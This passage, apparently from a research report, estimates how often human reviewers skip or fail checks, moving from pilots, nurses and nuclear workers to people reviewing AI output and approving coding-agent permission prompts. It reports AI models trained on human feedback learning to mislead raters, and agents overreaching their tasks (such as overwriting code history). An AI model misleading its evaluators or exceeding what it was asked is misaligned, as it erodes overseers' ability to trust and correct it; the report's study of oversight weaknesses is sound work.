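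The 49 per cent is a share of flights, while the 54 per cent in the older data is a share of errors. In the larger archive, violations were probably well under half of all errors. Crews averaged 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no violation, 3.9 on flights with one and 7.5 on flights with two or more. For violations to make up half of all errors, the flights with two or more would have needed an average of about ten violations each. That is unlikely, because Merritt and Klinect reported an average of about three errors of all kinds per flight in an earlier version of the archive.

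Part of the difference may come from the way observers count. If a crew misses the same call four or five times in one phase of a flight, observers record a single intentional error. This lowers the number of violations, but it may also count forgetfulness as a violation, since a pilot who keeps forgetting a call looks much like one who has stopped bothering to make it. Klinect acknowledged that observers can't know what a pilot intended and must rely on what they see and hear. In other cases the intent is clear, because crews discuss breaking a procedure in front of the observer, often to save time.

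Violations also look less harmless in the later data. Klinect said that about 20 per cent of them were linked to other errors, ten times the share that had consequences in the 1997–98 audits. Merritt and Klinect put the figure for all types of error together at about 25 per cent. A link to another error may be a looser test than the one Helmreich and colleagues used. But if the later figures are roughly right, pilots are not especially good at choosing which rules are safe to break.

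Military crews are similar. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell analysed 700 observations from the US Air Mobility Command between 2019 and 2023 and found at least one violation on 40 per cent of flights. On 10 per cent of flights, the crew failed to recognise, contain or correct a violation. Most violations involved checklists or the division of work between the pilot who flies and the pilot who monitors. Cord and Powell treat the violations as signs of a flawed process. The FAA's advice is consistent with this, since it suspects the procedure if 50 per cent of crews get a callout wrong and the crews if 5 per cent do.

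None of these figures gives the chance that a crew skips a particular check. If a flight had 50 required checks (an invented number) and the crew deliberately skipped each one 1.3 per cent of the time, nearly half of all flights would have at least one violation. Violations on 49 per cent of flights are therefore compatible with crews doing almost every check.

### Do violations cause errors?

Helmreich estimated that crews who violated procedures were 1.4 times as likely to make other types of error, and the relationship was stronger in the later archive. Breaking rules sometimes leads to mistakes, although the correlation alone does not show this. Helmreich and colleagues describe a first officer who ran the after-takeoff checklist from memory and failed to retract the landing gear. The captain had noticed the violation but said nothing.

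A correlation across thousands of flights doesn't show that violations cause errors, though. Flights with and without violations had about the same average number of threats, which counts against the idea that difficult flights produce both violations and errors. But tired or less skilled crews may be worse at both following procedures and flying accurately. A badly written checklist can encourage shortcuts and also confuse the people who try to follow it. A crew that loses time because of a mistake may skip a check to catch up, in which case the error causes the violation. Some observers may also record more violations and more errors than others do.

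To separate these explanations, an airline would have to get some crews to stop skipping checks, change nothing else, and see whether their other errors became less frequent. Without such a comparison, the archive is grounds for treating violations as a warning sign of other trouble, but not for predicting that unintentional errors would fall from 7.5 to 2.1 a flight if crews obeyed every rule.

### Double checks in hospitals

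Hospitals often require two people to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, watched 86 pairs of staff at Lausanne University Hospital prepare morphine for a mannequin in a mock patient room. Their department requires an independent double check for every opioid. The researchers had planted four faults based on real incidents, and they recorded how many pairs caught each one:

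- The open bottle of morphine had expired (63 per cent).
- The name and date of birth on the wristband differed slightly from the record (60 per cent).
- The cabinet held only the wrong strength or form of the drug (55 per cent).
- The record listed an opioid allergy (55 per cent).

For each fault, the pair's failure rate was between 0.37 and 0.45. The researchers also scored the double check itself against seven items.

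| Part of the double check | Pairs that did it |
|---|---|
| Check the dosage | 48% |
| Check the drug | 30% |
| Speak clearly and aloud | 30% |
| Look at the original prescription and drug | 29% |
| Check the patient's identity | 24% |
| Check the time | 12% |
| Check the route (by mouth or injection) | 9% |

The median pair did one of the seven checks, and the median pair of doctors did none. Staff most often checked the dosage, although 95 per cent of pairs had already drawn up the right volume.

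These numbers overstate the skip rate. Only 21 pairs checked the patient's identity during the double check, but 52 noticed the wrong wristband, so at least 31 must have noticed it another way, presumably while preparing the drug. Some omissions were also mistakes rather than violations. Before the training, only 22 per cent of participants rated their knowledge of the checking procedures as high, and leaving out a step through ignorance of the procedure is a mistake. Each pair also did the whole exercise together, which left little room for an independent check.

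Some participants gave the morphine despite knowing about the recorded allergy, because the patient had tolerated it before or because they doubted the record. Like the doctor who saw the wrong dose and signed anyway, they count towards the miss rate, *m*, even though they may have broken a rule.

Staff may do better or worse on ordinary shifts than in this simulation. They knew the aims of the exercise and had two assessors watching them, which should have made them more careful. Hannou and colleagues note that the stress of a simulation can also affect performance.

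Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses on real wards skipped fewer than one in ten double checks if any second check counts, but 99 in 100 if only an independent check counts. The rarity of independent checks may explain why the study found no clear link between double-checking and medication errors. Hannou and colleagues similarly attribute the failures of double-checking in the wider research mainly to poor adherence, not to the idea itself.

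### Ways around the barcode scanner

In some hospitals, a computer does part of the check. The nurse scans the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer compares them with the prescription. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which errors fell from 14.4 to 9.9 per cent of observations after hospitals introduced scanning.

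They also cite Koppel and colleagues, who documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. For example, staff attached patients' barcodes to computer carts, or scanned several patients' drugs in advance and then carried them around. In both cases the computer recorded a scan even though nobody had checked the drug against the wristband of the patient about to take it.

Van der Veen and colleagues disguised the purpose of their own study in four Dutch hospitals. An observer joined the drug round, supposedly to monitor how well the distribution system worked, and noted each departure from the ward's protocol. The nurses didn't know that anyone was recording their shortcuts, so they had less reason than pilots observed under LOSA to follow the rules more carefully than usual.

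Van der Veen and colleagues, however, treat any deviation from protocol as a workaround, so they count errors as well as violations. For example, a nurse may be disturbed and forget a patient, which is a lapse, or may not know the procedure. Protocols also differ between hospitals. If a patient is away or asleep, one of the four hospitals tells the nurse to leave the drug at the bedside, register it as given and check at 2 a.m. Two of the others tell the nurse not to give or register it, so a nurse who leaves the drug and registers it as given would break their rules but follow the first hospital's.

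### The reasons staff give

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies of the ways nurses get round obstacles in their work. The influences include practical factors, such as how an organisation arranges work or what a particular patient needs, and social ones, such as group norms, loyalty to colleagues and the wish to appear competent. A nurse may therefore have reasons to take a shortcut even when there is time to follow the rule. Only 17 of the 58 studies defined a workaround, and few measured the effects, so the review cannot establish how often nurses use workarounds.

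The pharmacy staff whom Jones and colleagues interviewed generally thought their routine violations were unlikely to do harm. They attributed situational violations to queues and absent colleagues. One dispenser did not properly measure the water for a child's antibiotic because the shop was crowded and noisy and the child's mother was upset. On reflection, the dispenser said they would not do it again.

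Another dispenser said that when a pharmacy fell behind, staff sent medicines out before the pharmacist had judged whether they were suitable for the patient. The pharmacist then went through the prescriptions in a batch at the end of the day, too late to stop a harmful combination of drugs from leaving the shop. Similarly, a team that reviews AI-written code after putting it into use may have a record of a review for every change, but a fault can do damage before the review takes place.

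The pharmacist who supplied the wrong strength of metformin eventually closed the shop rather than keep skipping the accuracy check. A second pharmacist arrived two hours later. Help came only after the work had stopped, which suggests that the violations had been hiding the staff shortage.

### Two-person checks at a nuclear site

The evidence from nuclear work is descriptive. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a safety review for a UK nuclear operator whose records linked a large proportion of human failures to checking tasks. Two-person checks had become superficial and habitual. Workers paid less attention to what they were checking and assumed the other person would spot any errors. As a result, they also placed less value on other safety-critical checks, including those meant to be fully independent.

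Some of the causes look like errors and others like violations. People understood terms such as "independent verification" very differently, and the procedures were ambiguous. Watson and Sides describe two operators who must both check that hazardous material is safe to move, but one only watches the other do it. This is a mistake if the second operator believes that watching counts as checking, and a violation if both know it doesn't and want to save time. Perceived time pressure could also lead staff to skip checks altogether, and some people who did check were reluctant to challenge a superior's work.

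Watson and Sides give no rates, but their account makes it hard to rely on Swain and Guttmann's estimate of 0.001 for failing to start a required check. The workers may well have started nearly every check, but starting one was no longer good evidence that they did it properly.

### From these trades to AI review

Pilots skip checks even though they are in the aircraft and an observer is sitting behind them. Most people who review AI output face no physical danger from a bad approval, and usually nobody is watching them. It would be surprising if they skipped almost no checks, so a plan that assumes a skip rate near zero needs its own evidence. Some of the checks they record as complete will probably not be real checks either. An approval log shows that someone clicked a button, which is about as weak as evidence of a real check as a scan of a barcode on a cart.

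These percentages cannot be used directly as values of the skip rate, *s*, because *s* concerns only faulty outputs, whereas LOSA observers count violations on all flights, whether or not there was anything for a check to catch. If doctors skip 30 per cent of all letters, *s* is 0.3 only if they skip faulty and correct letters equally often. It would be lower if faults made letters look odd and doctors read odd-looking letters more closely. But faults might also be concentrated in the long, complicated letters that people are most inclined to sign unread, which would make *s* higher.

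The work also differs, because pilots and nurses mostly check a task that they or a colleague have just carried out. They may therefore catch a fault during the task, as at least 31 pairs in Lausanne did with the wristband. Someone who receives a finished draft from an AI system has no such earlier chance, so a skipped check could do more harm in AI review than in a cockpit or at a bedside, even if people skipped checks equally often.

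Any measured rate may also apply only where it was measured. The share of errors that are violations ranges from 17 to 53 per cent across fleets of the same airline, so a skip rate from one hospital or software team is weak evidence about the rate in another.

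## How often do reviewers miss AI mistakes when they do look?

In several recent experiments, reviewers who examined AI output missed about half of its mistakes. If the miss rate, *m*, is 0.5 and the hospital's doctors skip 30 per cent of their checks, the reviewer failure rate, *F*, is 0.65. Even if the doctors skipped no checks, *F* would be 0.5.

### Silent defects in code

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of people overseeing a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and had the agent write the code. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but was still wrong, which the researchers call a silent defect. For example, code meant to calculate a member's balance ignored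 refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants let through 43 of 71 silent defects (61 per cent), although in 65 cases they did more than run the automatic check. In the other six they relied on that check alone and missed every defect. Counting those six as skipped checks gives a skip rate of 6/71 (0.08) and a miss rate of 37/65 (0.57) when participants did look.

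In 23 of the 65 cases, participants only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, and none of them caught the defect. In another 40, they tested for a problem that the task's requirements suggested. For instance, a participant could find the missing refunds by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero. Five of these 40 attempts tested for the wrong problem, and five exposed the defect without the participant recognising it. In four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it, and in the other 26 the participant fixed it. Participants fixed two more defects after reading the code.

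Most participants seem to have believed that they had checked properly. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. One explained that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another participant made less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, which is closer to a deliberate shortcut. A strict auditor could still count a generic check as no check, which would raise *s* to 29/71, or 0.41, and lower *m* to 14/42, or 0.33, while *F* stayed at 0.61.

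The 61 per cent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the refund task but only 8 per cent in the hardest one. The study also had no group that wrote the code without AI, so it can't establish whether participants would have made fewer mistakes on their own.

A simpler task produced a similar miss rate. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers ten short functions each. Each function had an AI-written assertion, a line of code that should raise an error if the function returns a wrong result. About half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers accepted 51 per cent of the wrong assertions and rejected 26 per cent of the correct ones, which is only slightly better than chance. Few of these errors came from programmers skipping the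 review, because the study excluded anyone who failed an attention check and discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds.

The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. One wrong assertion worked on ordinary lists but failed when one of the lists contained a duplicate, and 90 per cent of the people who saw it accepted it.

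*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Catching an error often made no difference to whether they revised their own ratings. They did so in 21 per cent of instances where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

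Automation bias is the usual explanation for such results. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute to it. Researchers measure the bias by planting errors in the AI's advice and seeing how much worse people's decisions become.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The doctors' first-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5 per cent of the time in the group with unaltered recommendations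 and 76.1 per cent of the time in the other group.

That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed set had good advice. If the doctors got 90.5 per cent of those right, they must have failed in about 38 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the bad advice. If they performed as well as the doctors with good advice, those who consulted it failed in about half of the cases with errors.

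All of these doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced automation bias somewhat, but it clearly didn't eliminate it. The AI Act relies on providers to keep overseers aware of this bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it arises in the deployer's workplace, where the provider has limited influence.

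The trial compared wrong advice with good advice, so part of the gap may come from losing the AI's help. A study by Jabbour and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice. McKnight's Senior Living reported that clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate without AI. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, so wrong diagnoses rose from 27 to 38 per cent. Most of those wrong diagnoses might have occurred without AI, so a reviewer who reaches the same wrong answer as the AI has not necessarily deferred to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also reduced accuracy below the level without AI.

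The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

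Other trials are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists overseeing AMIE, a medical AI system, usually identified the facts it had made up, and that the combination produced fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses, though that figure excludes any they missed. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Accuracy can improve overall even when reviewers miss many mistakes. If an AI system is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches and corrects half of its mistakes without rejecting any correct answers, the final result is right 97.5 per cent of the time.

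### Anchoring on a fluent answer

Automation bias can come from anchoring, in which a person starts from the first answer they see and adjusts it too little. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants estimated the probability of two possible answers, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

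Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. After hours of checking, they got 73 to 74 per cent of the questions right, while GPT-4 alone scored 75 per cent. They must therefore have rejected at least one correct answer for every wrong answer they corrected.

Their written explanations suggest why. When participants found nothing that contradicted GPT-4, they often took this as evidence that it was right. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." But a person who doesn't know a field may find no contradiction because they searched in the wrong place. Half of the participants received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer, and they did no better than the rest. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of the research questions it suggested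 were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

How strongly reviewers anchor on an AI output depends partly on how the software shows it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred especially strongly when an AI explanation came first. A doctor who receives a finished AI-written letter will, by default, see the AI's version before forming their own judgement.

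Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help reviewers find mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in Jabbour and colleagues' study, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy with the biased model only from 61.7 to 63.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Kaufman and Murali had expected written comments to help programmers judge the assertions, but found no overall benefit. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made programmers less accurate than complete comments did. They also made programmers more confident than they were with no comment.

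### Long watches and rare faults

Attention tends to fall when people watch a long time for something rare. There is little direct evidence of how quickly this affects people who review AI output. In a small pilot study by Kaufman and Murali, participants began to lose attention after ten items, so the main experiment was limited to ten. At the programmers' average of about two and a quarter minutes per item, a doctor with thirty letters would need more than an hour, and would have twenty letters left at the point where the pilot participants began to lose attention.

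In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, by contrast, people improved during the session, fixing 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three. Between the two rounds, they learned how their first solutions had performed. This feedback, or practice, evidently outweighed any fatigue over the six tasks. Neither study followed anyone through a working day.

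The rarity of faults is a separate problem, because it can affect even a fully alert reviewer. Suppose the hospital's doctors performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44 per cent of faulty outputs and objected to 10 per cent of correct ones. Of the 10,000 letters a year, 200 contain a wrong dose. The doctors would object to 88 of those and to 980 correct letters, so about eleven in twelve objections would be false alarms. In an experiment with equal numbers of faulty and correct letters, 81 per cent of their objections would be justified. A doctor who keeps finding her suspicions unfounded will probably raise fewer of them, and then more wrong doses will get through.

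In the coding experiment, even a short run of good output may have had this effect. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the code had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because those 11 cases came from six people. Participants also did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. Still, the lower rate after a correct task is consistent with the factory studies that Swain and Guttmann drew on, in which inspectors did worst when defects were rare.

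### Faults the reviewer doesn't know enough to see

Some reviewers pay attention and keep an open mind but lack the knowledge to recognise the fault. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study showed the same pattern. The review of medical education reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do.

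Experience with AI tools did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents fixed no more of the silent defects than those who seldom did. An AI tool may also be most helpful to the people least able to check its output. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

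Kaufman and Murali's results are an exception, because neither years of programming nor experience with assertions predicted how well people did. Perhaps this is because everything needed to judge an assertion was on the screen, so the task depended more on careful logic than on knowledge. Another ten programmers talked through their reasoning on five assertions each. They did well when they could match each part of the assertion to part of the function's description. They did badly when they relied on a feeling that the assertion looked right, and seven of the 12 answers that involved intuition were wrong.

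When the doctor checks the letter against the chart, expertise should therefore matter less for catching a dose that doesn't match than for catching one that matches but is wrong for a patient with kidney disease.

### Ratings that train AI models

Rater errors do further damage because AI companies train their models on people's ratings. If raters approve a wrong answer, training rewards the model for producing more like it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by giving people three to ten minutes to judge answers a model gave before and after such training. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved its wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming problems.

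*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) summarises work by Zhou and colleagues on several model families. The versions trained to follow instructions were right more often, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People overlooked some of these errors, especially on difficult questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback is not enough for research that is hard to supervise, because human approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

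It is less clear how often raters prefer a convincing wrong answer in ordinary use. Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, used AI search agents to check more than 2 million claims from those answers. Models' factual accuracy scores correlated only weakly with their popularity among voters, which is a reason not to treat approval as a sign of accuracy. The correlation doesn't provide a miss rate, however, because Arena does not report how often voters chose the less accurate answer. Many voters also probably never checked the facts, and a model can be perfectly accurate but unpopular because it refuses to answer.

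### A range for the miss rate

The lowest figure comes from a study of real patients' heart tracings that were read by a computer. *Black Box Warning*, a review of AI in infectious disease medicine, reports that clinicians in the study accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some may not have looked at the tracing, so the miss rate among those who did was at most a quarter.

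The table shows the main results on the same scale. For the three studies of diagnosis and mammography, it gives the share of final decisions that were wrong, whether or not the person followed the AI.

| Source | Reviewers | Let through or decided wrongly | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | 57% (33% on the strict count) | None |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | 51% | Rejected 26% of correct assertions |
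| *EduPanel* | Experts on teaching videos | 56% | Objected to 10% of correct ratings |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 doctors | About 38%, or 50% of those who looked | 9.5% wrong with unaltered advice |
| McKnight's Senior Living | Clinicians | 38% with a biased model | 27% wrong without AI |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 55–80%, depending on experience | 18–20% wrong with correct suggestions |
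| *Black Box Warning* | Clinicians reading heart tracings | At most 25% | None |

Most of these values lie between about 0.33 and 0.6. They are far above the 0.10 that Swain and Guttmann gave for a routine check with written materials, but the tasks were harder. None of the experiments asked people simply to compare one number with another, as the hospital's doctors do, and 0.10 may still be reasonable for that.

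For work that does require judgement, the miss rate is probably higher on the job than in the laboratory. Faults were common in the experiments, affecting 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions, half of the assertions and two-thirds of the coding tasks. Participants reviewed only a few items, knew that researchers were studying them and sometimes guessed what the study was about. After seeing their first results, one programmer suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. People at work rarely get such prompt feedback, and they often have less time. An editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, warned that clinicians' usual time pressures would probably make errors from automation bias worse.

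Reviewers might instead miss fewer mistakes in ordinary work than in experiments. A doctor has more at stake with a real patient than a volunteer has with an invented case, and researchers may plant faults that are harder to see than typical ones. The heart tracings are the only result here from ordinary care, and they have the lowest failure rate. But that may be because reading a heart tracing is a standard medical skill, and the clinician can check the tracing itself instead of relying on the computer's interpretation.

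Several of these experiments also used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and AI systems have improved since then. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may now invent fewer facts, but that their remaining mistakes can sound convincing enough that users miss them. Rarer, more plausible mistakes should be harder to catch than the ones in these studies.

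## Do developers read what coding agents ask them to approve?

Most of the experiments above were set up so that people looked at what they were judging. But developers using coding agents can approve an action in a second, and they may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Their choices are the largest recent record of people deciding whether an AI system may act.

### What a permission prompt shows

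Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. In its manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. An example approval prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a line stating that the command requires approval.

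The developer can then choose "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that kind, "yes, and switch to auto mode", or "no". They can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. A no without a comment usually stops the agent until the developer gives it new instructions. Three of the four options let the command run, and two of those also reduce later prompts.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, reports that most prompts in commercial products are a raw command on a single line. These prompts provide the least information of the designs reviewed, which gives developers little to base a decision on. Designs that show more, such as a preview of the changes to a file, exist mainly for edits and plans.

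Some actions never produce a prompt. Claude Code doesn't ask before running commands that only read or search files. Users can write rules that let other commands run without a prompt, or start a session in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts. In auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default in August 2026, a second AI model called a classifier, rather than the user, checks the actions.

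### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

Developers may well read the prompts, but a careful reader would still approve nearly all of them. Suppose five commands in 1,000 would do damage. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses only those five approves 99.5 per cent, while one who approves everything unread approves 100 per cent, so the approval rate barely distinguishes perfect review from no review. Real users refused about 30 prompts in 1,000, so they presumably read some of them, but the rate doesn't show whether they refused the right ones.

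Users are much more willing to reject a plan, which Claude Code can present before it starts editing. They rejected 39 per cent of plans, which Anthropic sees as evidence that they scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, since a plan is in ordinary language and sets the direction for a whole task. But the comparison exaggerates the difference. In Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user then explains what to change, so many of the rejections must be requests for a second draft rather than cases where the user caught a fault.

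Developers also approve finished code less readily. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They gave approval in 30 per cent of their earlier reviews and 37 per cent of their later ones. Most of the other reviews were comments rather than refusals, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 97 per cent either.

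A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command. Another 43 per cent allow any command that runs through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. The 97 per cent figure covers only the prompts that remain, so it leaves out many approvals that people gave in advance without seeing the command.

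Neither Anthropic nor the researchers discussed below report a rule that required developers to read every prompt, so approving one unread skips a check but usually isn't a violation. Bypass mode, which switches the prompts off, is harder to classify. Anthropic tells people to use it only in isolated environments, such as virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. Using it there is reasonable, but using it on a laptop that holds a company's passwords is risky, and is a violation if the employer forbids it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypass sessions ran in isolated environments.

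### The dangerous command

The approval rate would be more informative if we knew which commands users should have refused. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

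The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent, so their reviewer failure rate was 0.86. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
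| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have caught very little that the classifier missed. They blocked six of the 116 commands it allowed, but at their overall rate they would have blocked about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch, like the defects that successive factory inspectors all failed to find.

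Anthropic sells Claude Code, including the classifier, and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs. Some may have approved it, fairly reasonably, because they assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. Others may have read the command and made an error by not recognising the danger, but the totals don't separate them from the testers who never read it. Anthropic's article calls the participants professional testers, while the caption of a chart that Simon Willison described on his blog calls them paid developers.

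The change over a session is better evidence about attention. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Ignorance can't easily explain the drop, because testers wouldn't understand the commands less well as the session went on. Declining attention can, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster. But testers already approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in the session, so fatigue within a session can account for only a small part of the failures.

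### An independent experiment with plainer prompts

People did much better in an independent experiment with prompts in everyday language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

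Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Each prompt described what the assistant was about to do, such as reading recent bank transactions, instead of showing a command. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so there was often something to catch. The session was only 18 prompts long, and participants had answered questions about spending, deletion and private data just beforehand.

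Some of their approvals were hardly failures. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it publicly announce the user's trip. Yan counts both actions as overreach because neither was in the assigned task, but users are entitled to accept help they didn't request. Anthropic's testers had no comparable reason to want a clearly dangerous command.

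Another group in Yan's experiment saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved the other eight actions. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. In such a short session, the number of prompts seems to have mattered less than what people thought of each action.

### How good is the classifier?

The classifier's 89 per cent comes from clearly dangerous commands, and real cases can be less clear. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite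 the code's history.

Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action at the prompt. The cases are therefore a poor basis for comparing people with the classifier, but they show that some developers read prompts and act on them. Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews each action. Yan also cites an outside test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

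Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use agrees with the tester study but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have gone wrong more often partly because they involved riskier work. These comparisons alone don't settle whether automatic checks should replace prompts.

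### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts suggest that they read selectively. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Almost two-thirds (64 per cent) often did so for at least one type. Reviewing an agent's code carefully evidently doesn't make developers much more careful about approving its actions. The share was 61 per cent among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

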